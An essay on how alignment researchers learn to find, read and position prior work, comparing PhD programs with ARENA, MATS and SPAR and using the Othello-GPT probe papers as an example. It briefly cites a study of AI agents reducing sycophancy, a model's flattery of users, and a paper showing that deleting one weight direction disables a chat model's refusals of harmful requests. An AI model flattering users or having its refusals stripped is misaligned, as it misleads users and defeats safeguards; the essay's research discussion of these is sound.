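# Fellowships, Bootcamps and Doctoral Programs: How New Alignment Researchers Learn to Use Prior Work

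## Prior-work habits and the two routes into alignment research

Alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and how to detect when they do not. People enter the field by two main routes, a PhD or a short program of a few weeks or months, and many researchers take both. The main short programs are ARENA, MATS and SPAR.

Whatever the route, a new researcher has to learn prior-work habits: searching for earlier work on a question, reading and understanding it, comparing new results with it and citing it accurately. Positioning, the part that readers see, means stating what a result adds to, shares with or corrects in earlier work. Authors usually do this in a paper's introduction and again in a related-work section, which also describes the earlier work.

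Neel Nanda, who works at Google DeepMind and mentors MATS fellows, writes in *How to Become a Mechanistic Interpretability Researcher* (2025) that redoing existing work is a common mistake in the field, which tries to reverse-engineer what happens inside neural networks. Experimental evidence that knowing the literature improves results is thin, and one of the few tests used AI agents instead of people. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI research agents tried to reduce sycophancy, a model's habit of flattering its users. The team removed one part of the agents' setup at a time. With the full setup, the agents achieved 29.4% of the possible improvement, compared with 20.7% without a literature review. Removing internet access made no detectable difference. Each condition ran only once, so the result is suggestive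 at most.

### The routes and the forums

A bootcamp teaches technical skills through set exercises over a few weeks. The main example in alignment is the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator (ARENA). In a call for applicants, ARENA (2025) described the program as a four-to-five-week machine learning bootcamp and listed MATS among the places its alumni go next.

A fellowship lasts about three months, during which the participant works on a research project under a mentor. MATS (2026) funds fellows for twelve weeks, mostly in Berkeley and London, with mentors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organizations. Fellows can then apply for a funded research extension of 6 to 12 months. SPAR, the Supervised Program for Alignment Research, is part-time and remote, and pairs participants with mentors for three-month projects.

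A PhD usually takes three to six years. The student works under a supervisor, writes a thesis that must make an original contribution, and defends it before examiners. Nanda, who is otherwise harshly critical of academia, thinks PhDs work because of this apprenticeship.

Much alignment research first appeared on two linked websites rather than in journals or at conferences. The team behind LessWrong, a public forum for long posts and comments, launched the Alignment Forum in October 2018 as a site for technical alignment research. *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum* (Habryka, 2018) lists helping new people start research among the site's core goals. The two sites share a database. According to a 2021 user guide, *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?*, some 50 to 100 vetted members could post on the Alignment Forum without review, while everyone else could post on LessWrong and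 hope to be promoted to the Alignment Forum. Immediate publication and reader votes took over the role of journals. By then the forum held about two thousand posts. People who learned the field and first published mainly on these sites can be called "forum-native researchers", though they may also hold PhDs.

Forums are fast, but nobody has to ask how a post differs from earlier work. Jess Riedel and Dan MacKinlay, the managing editors of the peer-reviewed Alignment Journal, similarly complained when announcing it that forums and preprint servers avoid the delays of journals but generally don't certify quality. They also argued that some careful alignment work doesn't suit machine learning conferences, for instance because it doesn't improve a benchmark score. If they are right, some of the literature will stay on forums for reasons that have little to do with its quality, and a search of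 only conference papers will miss it.

### From a question to a stated difference

To find prior work on a question, a researcher needs the terms other people have used to write about it, which are often not the terms the researcher learned first. For example, a researcher might suspect that the model that grades a chatbot's answers during training has learned bad criteria. Alignment researchers call this grader a reward model. Researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the field that works on tasks such as translation and summarization, also build graders for machine-written text, which they call evaluation metrics. As Gehrmann (2025) points out in *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, both take generated text as input and return a score for its quality. Both can also rely on features unrelated to quality, so a search for "reward model" alone will miss much of what metrics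 researchers know about that problem. It helps to describe the object by its inputs, outputs and uses instead of its name, and then to ask who else would need such a thing.

Once the researcher has some search terms, the next step is to find a seed paper, one that is clearly about the question and has a useful list of references. A recent survey often works well because it already gathers some of the relevant papers. The choice matters more than it seems at the time, because it largely determines which community's work the researcher finds next.

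Citation chaining starts from the seed paper and goes backward through its references or forward through later papers that cite it. Someone who only goes backward will miss every correction published after the seed. Both directions tend to lead to papers from the same community. Gehrmann sampled up to 300 papers per year from each of two fields, reward models and metrics, from 2021 to 2025 and found that fewer than 10% of the papers cited were from the other field. The method was crude because it sorted cited papers by keywords in their titles and abstracts. Taken at face value, the result means that a reader who opens ten random references from a paper on reward models should expect fewer than one to be about metrics. Finding the other community's work usually takes a new search using its vocabulary.

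Chaining soon turns up more papers than anyone can read, so the researcher screens them by title and abstract. At this stage, one word with several meanings can mislead as much as two words for the same thing. In *Mechanistic?*, Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) distinguish four uses of "mechanistic" in interpretability research. The narrowest requires a claim about causes inside the model, and the broadest covers the whole field. They trace the confusion to a divide between NLP researchers who had long studied the insides of language models and a separate community that formed around the word. According to *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), NLP researchers at first accused the newer group of rediscovering their methods, and the newer group replied that its detailed explanations gave deeper insight. A researcher who screens for "mechanistic" will discard older papers on the same question and keep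 some that are barely related to it.

The term "alignment" is no more reliable for screening papers. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) mapped 6,442 papers from twelve conferences and found one cluster on deceptive or very capable systems and another on present harms such as social bias, with few papers in between and no agreement on what alignment means. A relevant paper may also be out of date. Nanda warns that interpretability goes through fads lasting about a year, and that newcomers who catch up by reading often take up a line of work after other researchers have found its limits and moved on.

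The papers that survive screening need close reading to establish what was measured, on which system, compared with what, and whether the conclusion follows. Abstracts rarely settle these questions, and a person who reads only abstracts will cite papers for their headline claims. Nanda tells beginners that many papers are misleading or false.

Close reading also helps researchers find baselines, the existing methods to compare a new one with. Nanda writes in *Highly Opinionated Advice on How to Write ML Papers* that a common mistake is to show that a technique gets decent results without showing whether it beats the plausible alternatives. Researchers cannot compare a method with an alternative they have never heard of, so a poor choice of search terms can lead to a missing baseline months later. Gehrmann found such a gap in a test of reward models on translation. The test had no translation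 metric among its baselines, although a three-year-old metric outscored the two best models on translation from English into Chinese.

The last step is to state how the new work differs from prior work. Nanda advises being extremely clear about which parts are new, above all in the introduction and the related work, because the same paper can come across as arrogant or as a modest increment depending on what it claims. One of Nanda's examples is a paper showing that removing a single direction from a chat model's weights stops it from refusing harmful requests. Researchers already knew that models represent many concepts as directions and that further training easily breaks a model's refusals. The new findings were that refusal in particular works this way and that an interpretability tool could remove it with little compute.

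In practice, researchers return to earlier steps. A paper found by chaining gives them a better search term, and a close reading sometimes shows that the question needs rewording.

### An example: the Othello model

Two papers from 2022 and 2023 show what the later steps look like when they go well. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) asked whether language models only memorize surface patterns or build some internal picture of whatever produced their data. They trained a small GPT-style model on 20 million randomly played games of Othello, a board game on an eight-by-eight grid in which a move flips the opponent's discs that it encloses. The training data contained only lists of moves, without the board or the rules. Even so, the move the model rated most likely was illegal only 0.01% of the time.

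An earlier study by Toshniwal and colleagues trained models on chess moves and found that they appeared to track the board. Li and colleagues positioned their own work in two sentences, crediting that study with the approach and then noting that it had left open what form any representation inside the model took.

They used probes to look inside the network. Each layer of a neural network produces a long list of numbers, called activations. A probe is a small separate classifier that researchers train to read one fact from those numbers, in this case whether a given square is black, white or empty. If it succeeds on examples outside its training data, the information must be in the activations in some form. A linear probe can only multiply each number by a fixed weight and add up the results. A non-linear probe has an extra layer, so it can combine the numbers in more complicated ways, but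 it is also harder to trust because a powerful enough probe could work out the board by itself from simpler information.

The linear probes got at least 20% of squares wrong in every layer, while the best non-linear probe got 1.7% wrong. Li and colleagues concluded that if the model had a representation of the board, it was not a simple linear one. They then altered the activations until the probe's output showed a different position, and the model chose moves that were legal in that position. So the model was using the information that the probe had detected.

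Other interpretability work had led Nanda to expect that networks store features as directions, which a linear probe can read. This Othello result looked like a counterexample. In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, a post based on about 20 hours of experiments with the model, data and code that Li had released, Nanda traced the problem to the labels. The model plays both sides, so it records discs as "mine" and "yours", but the probes had been trained to detect black and white.

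A little algebra shows why a linear probe fails here. For one occupied square, let *s* be +1 if the disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and let *t* be +1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is. The disc is black exactly when *s* and *t* have the same sign. If the activations contain just these two numbers, a linear probe computes *as* + *bt* and outputs "black" when the sum exceeds some threshold *k*. The probe gets both black cases right only if *a* + *b* and −*a* − *b* each exceed *k*, which requires *k* to be negative. It gets both white cases right only if *a* − *b* and −*a* + *b* are each no more than *k*, which requires *k* to be zero or above. No choice of weights and threshold meets both conditions. If the probe only has to classify the disc as "mine" or "yours", it can ignore *t* and use the sign of *s*. Nanda guessed that the non-linear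 probe had learned to combine the two numbers.

The post grew into a paper, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, which reports these accuracies:

| Probe | Labels | Best accuracy in any layer |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | black, white, empty | 75.0% |
| Non-linear | black, white, empty | 98.7% |
| Linear | mine, yours, empty | 99.6% |

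The simpler account also made the model's board simpler to edit. Adding one vector at each layer worked about as well as Li and colleagues' elaborate procedure, averaging 0.10 errors per test position compared with 0.12 for theirs.

By Nanda's account, the follow-up built directly on Li's paper, its contribution was to find the board with linear probes, and the write-up had to avoid taking credit for Li's work. Li and colleagues had trained the model, discovered that it tracks the board, and tested this by intervention. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg could claim the change of labels, the linear form it revealed, and the simpler edit. They wrote that their results add to the earlier paper and do not contradict it. That is accurate about the measurements, since linear probes for black and white do fail, but generous about the interpretation, because the representation turned out to have a simple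 linear form after all. Wattenberg co-wrote both papers, which may partly explain the generosity.

The paper also places the work in a wider literature than the post did. For the idea that features are directions, the post refers readers to *Toy Models of Superposition*, a then-recent work from the interpretability community, while the paper traces it to 2013 NLP research on word vectors by Mikolov and colleagues. The paper appeared in December 2023 at BlackboxNLP, an NLP workshop, and its references include a post on the Alignment Forum. Among later papers, *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) credits both Li's paper and Nanda's post in its related-work section, and *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) tests the hypothesis again with a different method, meant to avoid weaknesses in the earlier studies.

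### Recall and its blind spot

The Othello project depended little on searching for prior work, because Nanda already had the paper he was building on, and its probes were the obvious baselines. In other projects the search is the hard part, and researchers can measure how well it succeeds.

Recall is the share of the relevant earlier papers that a search finds or a reference list includes. If 40 earlier papers bear on a question and a researcher finds 23 of them, recall is 23/40, or 57.5%. Recall is hard to measure because the researcher does not know how many relevant papers exist.

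Researchers can estimate how many relevant papers exist with a standard method that biologists use to count fish. They search twice by separate means and see how far the results overlap. If one search finds 20 papers, another finds 15, and 12 appear in both, the estimated total is 20 × 15 / 12 = 25. Together the searches have found 23 different papers, so recall seems to be 92%, and the researcher stops searching. But suppose there are actually 40 relevant papers, of which 25 use the vocabulary of the researcher's own community and 15 use another. If both searches used the familiar vocabulary, the estimate covers only the 25 and misses the other 15. Similarly, when every new paper cites only papers the researcher has already seen, that is good evidence that the search has covered one community's literature, but very weak evidence that it has covered any other's.

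Even high recall is weak evidence of understanding, because an author can copy references from a survey or another paper without opening them. The way an author cites a paper gives some indication of how well they understood it. When Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg discuss ways of editing a model's activations, they cite five papers together in a single clause about methods that use optimization. This is normal and useful, but a reader cannot tell from it how well they knew the five. They discuss Li and colleagues in more detail, describing what the earlier work did, rerunning its probes, explaining why the linear ones failed and listing what remains of the original claims, which they could not have done from the abstract alone. A paper with 15 references, three of them discussed this thoroughly, may show better prior-work habits than a paper with 80 references cited in groups.

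### Which steps each route trains, and how one could tell

The routes leave different steps to the learner. At a bootcamp, the teachers have already found the papers. ARENA (2026) has participants replicate results from key interpretability papers, which gives them good practice in close reading but none in choosing search terms. In a fellowship, a mentor usually brings a research agenda (MATS organizes its projects into streams on this basis) and may well supply the seed papers and standard baselines too, but the fellow still has to say what is new. A doctoral student has years to read and examiners to satisfy, but can also absorb one community's vocabulary so thoroughly that they miss work from neighboring communities. These are inferences from how the routes work, not measurements of what anyone learned.

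No published study appears to have tested this directly, though a test would not be hard to design. Specialists would assemble the relevant papers on some question, searching in every vocabulary they know. People from both routes would then get the same question and the same number of hours. The organizers would measure recall, the share of the assembled papers each person found. Judges who did not know the participants' backgrounds would score how accurately each person stated the difference between a new result and the closest earlier one.

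Published papers are a source of evidence that is easier to collect. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) sets out a protocol that could serve as a model. Two people independently check a random sample of at least 30 alignment papers from four areas for five yes-or-no markers, then report how often they agree. The markers concern other practices, such as testing for the worst case, but the same design could be used to check whether a paper names the closest earlier result, describes it correctly, compares against it in an experiment and cites anything from outside its own community. Comparing two routes would require a sample much larger than 30. In a pilot with ten papers, the upper limit for how common one practice might be was 27.8%, which is the formula's result when none of the ten papers shows the practice.

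Sorting people into groups would be difficult even with a larger sample. Of the 26 people who completed ARENA's course in June 2026, twelve already held or were pursuing a doctorate. Papers are even harder to assign because they have several authors. The Othello follow-up grew from one person's weekend project into a paper by three people at a company and two universities. Its statement of contributions credits Andrew Lee, of the University of Michigan, with leading the write-up and running all the experiments. Without such a statement, an outsider can't tell whose training a related-work section reflects.

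## How doctoral programs teach students to use the literature

Doctoral students must work with earlier research many times over several years, and more experienced people check most of what they produce. In machine learning, students do this mainly for seminars, a qualifying exam or literature review, a thesis proposal, conference papers and the thesis. The written rules of Georgia Tech, Carnegie Mellon and the University of Edinburgh describe in some detail what students must produce. There is much weaker evidence that this work teaches them to use the literature well.

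### Seminars and reading groups

In a graduate seminar, students read papers every week and write about them before class. In a 2023 computer science course at the University of Chicago, for example, each student had to submit a short reaction to one paper a week, covering its main ideas, how its approach compares with prior work, and its strengths and weaknesses. This gives students regular practice in comparing a result with earlier ones, although they can get by with paraphrasing the paper's own related-work section.

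The Chicago students also did a research project and handed in a draft related-work section four weeks before the final paper. An instructor can then point out a missing baseline while the student still has time to run it.

Some seminars imitate peer review. Northwestern University's *Reading, Reviews & Presentations* describes a 2026 seminar on computer networking in which students review papers for originality, significance, clarity and methodology, then meet as a mock committee to accept or reject them. Judging originality requires knowledge of earlier research, so students practice relating other people's papers to prior work. They get less practice in searching, because the course provides a list of required papers.

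Many research groups also run reading groups, where members take turns giving a short, ungraded talk on a recent paper. This could build the habit of keeping up with new work. A group that always picks papers from the same few conferences will also teach its members a single community's vocabulary.

### The qualifying exam and the first literature review

Georgia Tech's *Machine Learning PhD Handbook* (2026) describes a qualifying exam in the form of a one-semester literature review, which students normally take at the end of their second year. The student and a committee of three professors agree on four or five influential papers or books. The student writes a summary of each, covering its importance and weaknesses, and then has a 90-minute oral exam. The student's talk can last at most 40 minutes, and every professor has to bring at least one technical question. The student's advisor may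 sit on the committee but not chair it. Students who fail the written or the oral part have to redo the whole exam the next semester, and they get only two attempts.

Questioning students for an hour on a reading list should build close reading, since a student who has read only the abstracts is unlikely to answer the technical questions well. It does little to teach students to find papers. The works are few and famous, and the committee approves the list, so a student could pass without ever having tracked down an obscure paper.

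The University of Edinburgh's School of Informatics asks for a literature search much earlier. According to its *1st year timeline*, students submit an outline proposal and a literature review between the fourth and sixth months. The review must justify their planned approach, and the supervisor must give detailed feedback within three weeks. The school also directs students to course notes on finding relevant publications. In the ninth month, students submit a longer document, typically 15 to 25 pages, that must describe what others have already done.

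In the tenth month, a panel that includes at least one person from outside the supervision team reviews the student. Among other things, it considers whether the student has overlooked relevant work or alternative approaches. The outsider matters because a supervisor often shares the student's vocabulary, and therefore the student's blind spots. This review is the closest any of these rules comes to a check on recall, but it works only if someone on the panel knows the missing papers. Students are on probation until the end of the year, and a bad review can move them to a lower degree.

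Standards for length vary even within one university. The Edinburgh Centre for Robotics asks first-year students for an initial literature review of at least 1,500 words, or about three pages. Carnegie Mellon University's *PhD Program Checklist* (2022), for robotics students, lists no separate literature exam among its milestones. Students must demonstrate research, speaking and writing skills by the end of the third year, so faculty probably judge how students use the literature when they judge the students' research.

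### The proposal, the papers and the thesis

In a thesis proposal, students have to explain how their research relates to prior work before the research is finished. At Georgia Tech, the student alone writes a document of up to 30 pages that describes the context of the research, what is done and what remains, and makes clear throughout which contributions will be original. Three professors read it and question the student after a talk. The recommended deadline is the end of the fourth year, by which time many students have already published much of what they propose. Edinburgh's proposal is due in the ninth month, when it is still easy to change topic but the student knows far less about the field.

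Students submit papers to conferences, where anonymous reviewers check them. After a rejection, the student revises the paper and sends it elsewhere, often several times. The University of Edinburgh's *Year 2 timeline* allows a paper for submission to serve as the second-year progress report and advertises an annual workshop on writing one. Repeated submission could teach students to expect reviewers to ask how their method differs from earlier ones.

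Reviewers are not a dependable check, however. In *Why You Shouldn’t Do a PhD*, a former doctoral student in technical AI safety compares peer review to a random number generator. In *Scholars Before Researchers*, Boote and Beile (2005) cite an analysis from a very different field, covering 142 reviews of manuscripts submitted to a teacher education journal. Of the 369 criticisms in those reviews, 29 concerned an inadequate literature review and 20 a failure to link the findings to the literature, so at least 65% of the reviews contained neither complaint.

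Doctoral students also review papers for conferences. They write a report, and a more senior reviewer reads it alongside the others and recommends a decision. Students often learn about using prior work afterward, when they read the other reports and find that another reviewer knew of an earlier result that undermines the paper.

The thesis gets the most formal check. Georgia Tech requires a committee of five, including one member from outside both the program and the student's home department. Three members receive the full draft at least two weeks before deciding whether it is ready to defend. According to *Implementation of Monitoring and Milestones in ILCC*, students at Edinburgh's institute for language research defend a draft at least six months before submission so that they have time to act on the criticism.

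A machine learning thesis does not necessarily contain a fresh literature review, though. Edinburgh's *Year 3 timeline* suggests writing papers for publication and turning them into chapters. To do this well, a student has to merge several related-work sections, some of them years old, and search for work that has appeared since. But a student can also paste in the old sections without filling their gaps.

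### Length and coursework in the United States and Europe

American programs generally take students straight from a bachelor's degree and start with courses, while European programs more often expect a master's degree and start with research.

| | Georgia Tech, machine learning | Carnegie Mellon University, robotics | University of Edinburgh, informatics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coursework | 11 courses, plus ethics training and the exam | Two blocks of at least 48 units each | Short training courses |
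| Proposal | By the end of year 4 | Year 4 | Month 9 |
| Finish | Dismissal possible after 8 years | Year 5 | Planned for the end of year 3 |

The gap is smaller than it looks, because some of Edinburgh's students first spend a year on a research master's as part of a combined four-year program. Coursework can also help with the vocabulary problem. Two of Georgia Tech's eleven courses must come from outside machine learning and form a coherent minor. A student who takes them in linguistics or statistics, for example, learns some of the terms that field uses to describe its results.

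### What finished dissertations contain

Boote and Beile tested whether doctoral students finish their programs able to review a literature. They drew a stratified random sample of 30 dissertations from 2000, all from three state-funded American colleges of education, and scored 12 of them in full. Their rubric had 12 criteria covering the choice of literature, its synthesis, the discussion of research methods, the significance of the problem and the writing. They scored each criterion from 1 to 3, except for one that went up to 4. For synthesis, a dissertation scored 1 if its author accepted the literature at face value, 2 if the author critiqued some of it, and 3 if the author offered a new perspective.

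| Criterion | Mean score | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Justified what to include and exclude | 1.08 | 3 |
| Synthesized the literature and gained a new perspective | 1.42 | 3 |
| Explained why the problem matters to scholars | 1.92 | 3 |
| Identified the field's main methods and their pros and cons | 1.92 | 4 |
| Placed the research in its historical context | 2.33 | 3 |
| Acquired and developed the subject's vocabulary | 2.33 | 3 |
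| Identified the important variables and phenomena | 2.33 | 3 |

Twelve whole-number scores that average 1.08 must add up to 13, so eleven of the twelve authors got the minimum on the first criterion, which means they did not discuss at all how they decided what to include. This criterion is the closest to search, but critics of the rubric disputed it most because even the best dissertations did badly on it. A student can search thoroughly without describing the search, and hardly any machine learning papers apart from formal surveys would score above 1 either. The low score for synthesis is more worrying because positioning depends on that skill.

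Individual dissertations averaged between 1.42 and 2.91 overall. The college in the national top 15 averaged 2.12, the one in the top 30 averaged 2.40 and the unranked one averaged 1.73. With only four dissertations from each, these differences were not statistically significant. Scores also varied widely within each college, which Boote and Beile tentatively attributed to differences between supervisors. If they are right, the supervisor who reads a student's drafts matters more than the program's formal milestones.

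Older research that they summarize suggests how supervisors can fail to teach the skill. In a 1987 study by Zaporozhetz, doctoral candidates in education felt that their library skills were inadequate. Their advisors expected advanced skills but knew little about searching themselves. The advisors also ranked the literature review as the least important chapter, and most thought students could write it with little help. A 1988 case study in psychology by Hjørland examined a dissertation that would probably have satisfied most committees, but the candidate's weak searching had led to many false claims about the state of knowledge.

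Final examiners do seem to care about the literature review, though they read it only after the research is over. Mullins and Kiley interviewed experienced Australian examiners for a 2002 study and found that they usually expected a thesis to pass, but a poor literature review made them go through the methods and conclusions much more carefully.

These studies are small and old, and the dissertations in Boote and Beile's sample predate Google Scholar. Researchers have since produced a small literature on assessing doctoral literature reviews, but nobody appears to have scored machine learning theses in the same way. Boote and Beile argue that reviewing is harder in education than in most fields, because researchers there share few problems, methods or standard works. Machine learning has common benchmarks, and conference reviewers have usually seen parts of a thesis before the committee does.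 The scores are therefore weak evidence about machine learning students. The explanation could still apply to them, since a supervisor in any field may assume that somebody else has taught students how to search.

### Old papers and other fields

Another way to test doctoral training is to look at what fields full of PhDs and PhD students cite. This can show whether the degree is enough to prevent neglect of prior work, though it can't separate the degree's effect from everything else that shapes a field.

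The best-known study of this kind, *Forgotten Knowledge* (Singh, Rungta and colleagues, 2023), analyzed about 71,500 NLP papers and found that 62% of the works they cited were from the previous five years. The share of citations going to papers at least ten years old rose to about 30% by 2014, then fell to about 17.5% in 2021. Reference lists grew by 42% over the same seven years, so part of the fall could be due to researchers citing as many older papers as before and adding newer ones. That doesn't explain all of it, because the number of older papers cited also fell. If a typical list grew from 100 references to 142, the number of older papers on it dropped from about 30 to 25.

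*Citation Amnesia* (Wahle, Ruas and colleagues, 2024) extended the comparison to 20 fields. Cited papers were on average 9.4 years old in NLP and 9.6 in machine learning, compared with 11.5 in mathematics and 14.9 in history. Citations to papers more than ten years old had fallen from their peak by 12.8% in NLP and 5.5% in machine learning, but by only 2.2% on average across the 20 fields. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) reports that industry-funded AI research also cited increasingly recent papers between 2018 and 2022.

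A field may cite fewer old papers simply because it is growing faster. If the number of new papers rises by a constant fraction *g* each year, the share of all existing papers that are at least ten years old is 1/(1 + *g*)<sup>10</sup>. That share is 39% with growth of 10% a year and 16% with growth of 20%. Authors who picked their references at random would therefore cite far fewer old papers in the faster-growing field, without being any more neglectful.

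Wahle and colleagues tried to rule out growth in the number of papers as the explanation by dividing the average citation age by the logarithm of the number of papers, and they still found a decline. But that correction can produce a decline by itself. If the average age stayed at ten years while annual output rose from 10,000 papers to 100,000, the corrected figure would fall by a fifth. Their correlations are better evidence, but they are mixed. In NLP, citation age was only weakly correlated with the number of papers (0.19). In computer science as a whole, citation age fell as the number of papers rose between 2010 and 2020 (−0.54), as the growth explanation predicts.

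Recent citations are not always a bad sign either. *Citing Less Critically* (2026) compares the works that human authors cite with those that six language models choose. The human authors cited more recent work, and the gap was largest for citations that drew a contrast. Authors would produce this pattern by comparing their method with the latest alternatives, which is a good habit. Citation ages can show that a field's attention has shifted, but not how many of the missing papers were relevant.

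The evidence on outside work has a similar weakness. *How Does Research Evolve?* (2026) covers papers from 2015 to 2024 and finds that NLP, machine learning and computer vision papers cite their own community 2.1 to 2.7 times as often as they would if authors chose papers at random. Some of this preference is sensible, because an NLP paper is more likely than a vision paper to bear on an NLP question. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) finds that the preference has weakened over time. In the subfield labeled "AI", it fell from 2.0 times the rate expected by chance to 0.4. A real research community is unlikely to cite itself less than half as often as chance predicts, so the 0.4 may partly reflect how the study sorted papers. The general trend is still compatible with the first paper's result, because fields can cite more outside work than they used to and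 still favor their own.

Gehrmann's comparison of reward models and evaluation metrics is more telling because the two do nearly the same job. Papers in the two fields rarely cited each other, while almost 40% of the citations in reward-model papers were to other work on rewards or reinforcement learning. Reward-model papers also cited mostly work from machine learning venues and little from NLP venues. A doctorate in either field evidently does not guarantee that a researcher will find the other field's work.

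### The argument over the length of a PhD

A PhD is also slow. *Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD*, whose author quit a German program, puts the length at three to seven years depending on the country. Students may wait months or years to learn whether a project worked. They may also see their supervisor only once a week and find that the supervisor isn't an expert on their topic. This is particularly bad for learning to use prior work, because the supervisor is the person best placed to notice that a result already exists. The post also warns that another group can publish the same result first and wipe out months of work, which even a perfect literature search at the start would not prevent.

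According to the post, people inside AI companies also hear sooner which problems are urgent. Some of what they hear will be unpublished, so a doctoral student can't find it by searching.

Adam Gleave, who co-founded the alignment research organization FAR.AI, replies to complaints like these in *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD* (2024). He expects that many of the drawbacks people blame on PhDs come from open-ended, exploratory research, and that any route to leading a research project involves plenty of it. He thinks the alternatives are usually much worse at training research leads, but he does not recommend a PhD for most jobs in AI safety. Even the case against the PhD partly supports his view, because it includes the point that the degree gives students the freedom to have ideas, watch them fail and gradually get better at judging them. One commenter there adds that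 for people without a PhD, doing one is the easiest way to get research funding, and that students can attend fellowships along the way.

The hardest objection to answer is that AI may change too fast for a long apprenticeship to be worthwhile. *You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)*, a post from late 2024 aimed partly at people finishing MATS, concedes that academic start dates are rigid. Someone who applies in December 2026 would normally start around September 2027 and finish a three-year program in 2030 or a five-year one in 2032.

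A simple calculation shows what the disagreement turns on. Suppose that a person's research will matter for another *T* years and that a PhD takes *p* of them. During the PhD, the student does a fraction *q* of the useful research they would have done elsewhere, and afterward *m* times as much. For *T* greater than *p*, the PhD comes out ahead if

*qp* + *m*(*T* − *p*) > *T*, or equivalently *m* > (*T* − *qp*)/(*T* − *p*).

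If a PhD takes five years, *q* is one half, and the research will matter for ten years (*T* = 10), the student has to become at least 1.5 times as productive as they would have been otherwise. If the research will matter for seven years, they have to become at least 2.25 times as productive, and if it will matter for five years or fewer, no improvement is large enough. So people who fully agree about the quality of doctoral training can disagree about the PhD because they expect different values of *T*.

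They can also disagree about *q*. The 2024 post argues that a PhD is often better than doing research independently. For someone whose realistic alternative is working alone, *q* could be above 1, and they would lose nothing by doing the PhD even if time is short. For someone with an offer from a good alignment team, *q* may be well below one half. By waiting, that person might miss the chance to join a field early. Neel Nanda told 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organization, that he got into interpretability when the field was tiny, and that people who join a fast-growing field can very quickly be among its most experienced members.

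In that September 2025 interview with the podcast host Robert Wiblin, Nanda calls it completely false that people need to finish a PhD. He advises them to treat it as an environment for gaining skills and to leave when a better opportunity comes along. How much practice in using prior work a student misses by leaving early depends on the program. A student who leaves Edinburgh after a year has written a literature review, received detailed comments on it and defended a proposal before an outsider, while one who leaves Georgia Tech at the same point has mostly taken courses and misses the exam on the literature, which comes a year later.

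## What ARENA, MATS and SPAR ask participants to do

ARENA participants do coding exercises, MATS fellows write a research plan and present a poster, and SPAR participants write reports and present at a virtual conference. Organizers set these tasks because the programs are too short for doctoral milestones. A doctoral student at Edinburgh gets up to six months to write a first literature review. In that time, someone could finish ARENA and then the main part of either MATS or SPAR.

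### Five weeks of exercises at ARENA

ARENA held its eighth course in London from May 25 to June 26, 2026. The optional first week covered the basics of neural networks. Participants then spent a week each on interpretability, reinforcement learning (training a system by rewarding good behavior) and evaluations (tests of what language models can do and tend to do), followed by a week on capstone projects. On a normal day in the taught weeks, participants heard a lecture in the morning and then worked through exercises in pairs, with teaching assistants on call.

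Some of the interpretability exercises replicate key papers. One covers indirect object identification, in which a language model reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and has to predict "Mary". Researchers traced this ability to a small set of the model's components. To replicate the result, participants write code that runs the model on two slightly different sentences and copies one component's activations from the first run into the second. If the prediction changes a lot, that component matters for the task.

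People who have done this can tell which choices the paper's result depends on, such as how the second sentence differs from the first. Nanda's Othello result came from similar work on another team's model.

Before the close reading begins, the staff choose the papers, replicate the results, split the code into exercises that each test one idea, and add hints where they got stuck themselves. They also keep the material current. ARENA, which warns that methods in AI safety can become obsolete within months, added several newer interpretability techniques to its 2026 course. Since the staff choose the papers, participants get no practice in searching for them. They also don't have to work out whether a finding is new, because they know somebody has already published it.

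That is a reasonable tradeoff for a course that mainly teaches engineering. The interpretability week was already so full that some participants reported finishing only about half of it.

The capstone week is closer to real research because participants run a small project of their own, but it also includes career planning. In June 2026, participants heard careers talks from staff of MATS and Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI systems for deceptive behavior, and could meet former participants who now work in the field. They had at most five days for career planning, experiments and any search to check whether their capstone idea was new. A hackathon gave them a second chance to run a short project, but several still suggested making the capstone or project parts longer.

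### What ARENA's surveys measured

ARENA surveyed all 26 participants before the first day and again on the last. They rated their own skills from 1 (complete beginner) to 10 (complete expert).

| Skill | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network fundamentals | 5.7 | 8.0 |
| PyTorch, the standard programming library | 4.3 | 7.0 |
| Interpretability overall | 3.7 | 6.3 |
| Identifying circuits inside a model | 4.3 | 7.9 |
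| Building a small transformer from scratch | 6.6 | 9.2 |
| Reinforcement learning overall | 3.0 | 6.0 |
| Building an agent with PPO, a common training method | 2.9 | 7.6 |
| Evaluations overall | 3.7 | 7.3 |
| Designing an evaluation | 5.0 | 8.1 |
| Building a language model agent | 4.5 | 8.3 |

(ARENA's summary gives 6.4 instead of 6.3 for interpretability.) The previous course, in January and February 2026, had similar results. Its 29 participants went from 3.7 to 7.0 in interpretability, from 4.0 to 7.0 in reinforcement learning and from 4.5 to 7.9 in evaluations.

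These are self-ratings without a comparison group, from people who had just spent five weeks on a course they enjoyed. ARENA tried to check the ratings by asking participants how accurate their first ones looked in hindsight. Most thought they were about right, a sizable minority said they had rated themselves too low, and two said too high. Participants also estimated that learning the material on their own would have taken them 9.6 weeks, instead of the four weeks of teaching.

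In all three technical subjects, participants rated themselves higher at the end on the specific tasks than on the subject as a whole. They were fairly confident that they could build a PPO agent (7.6) but rated themselves only a little above the middle of the scale in reinforcement learning (6.0). One plausible explanation is that a subject contains much more than a week of exercises can cover, including unassigned papers.

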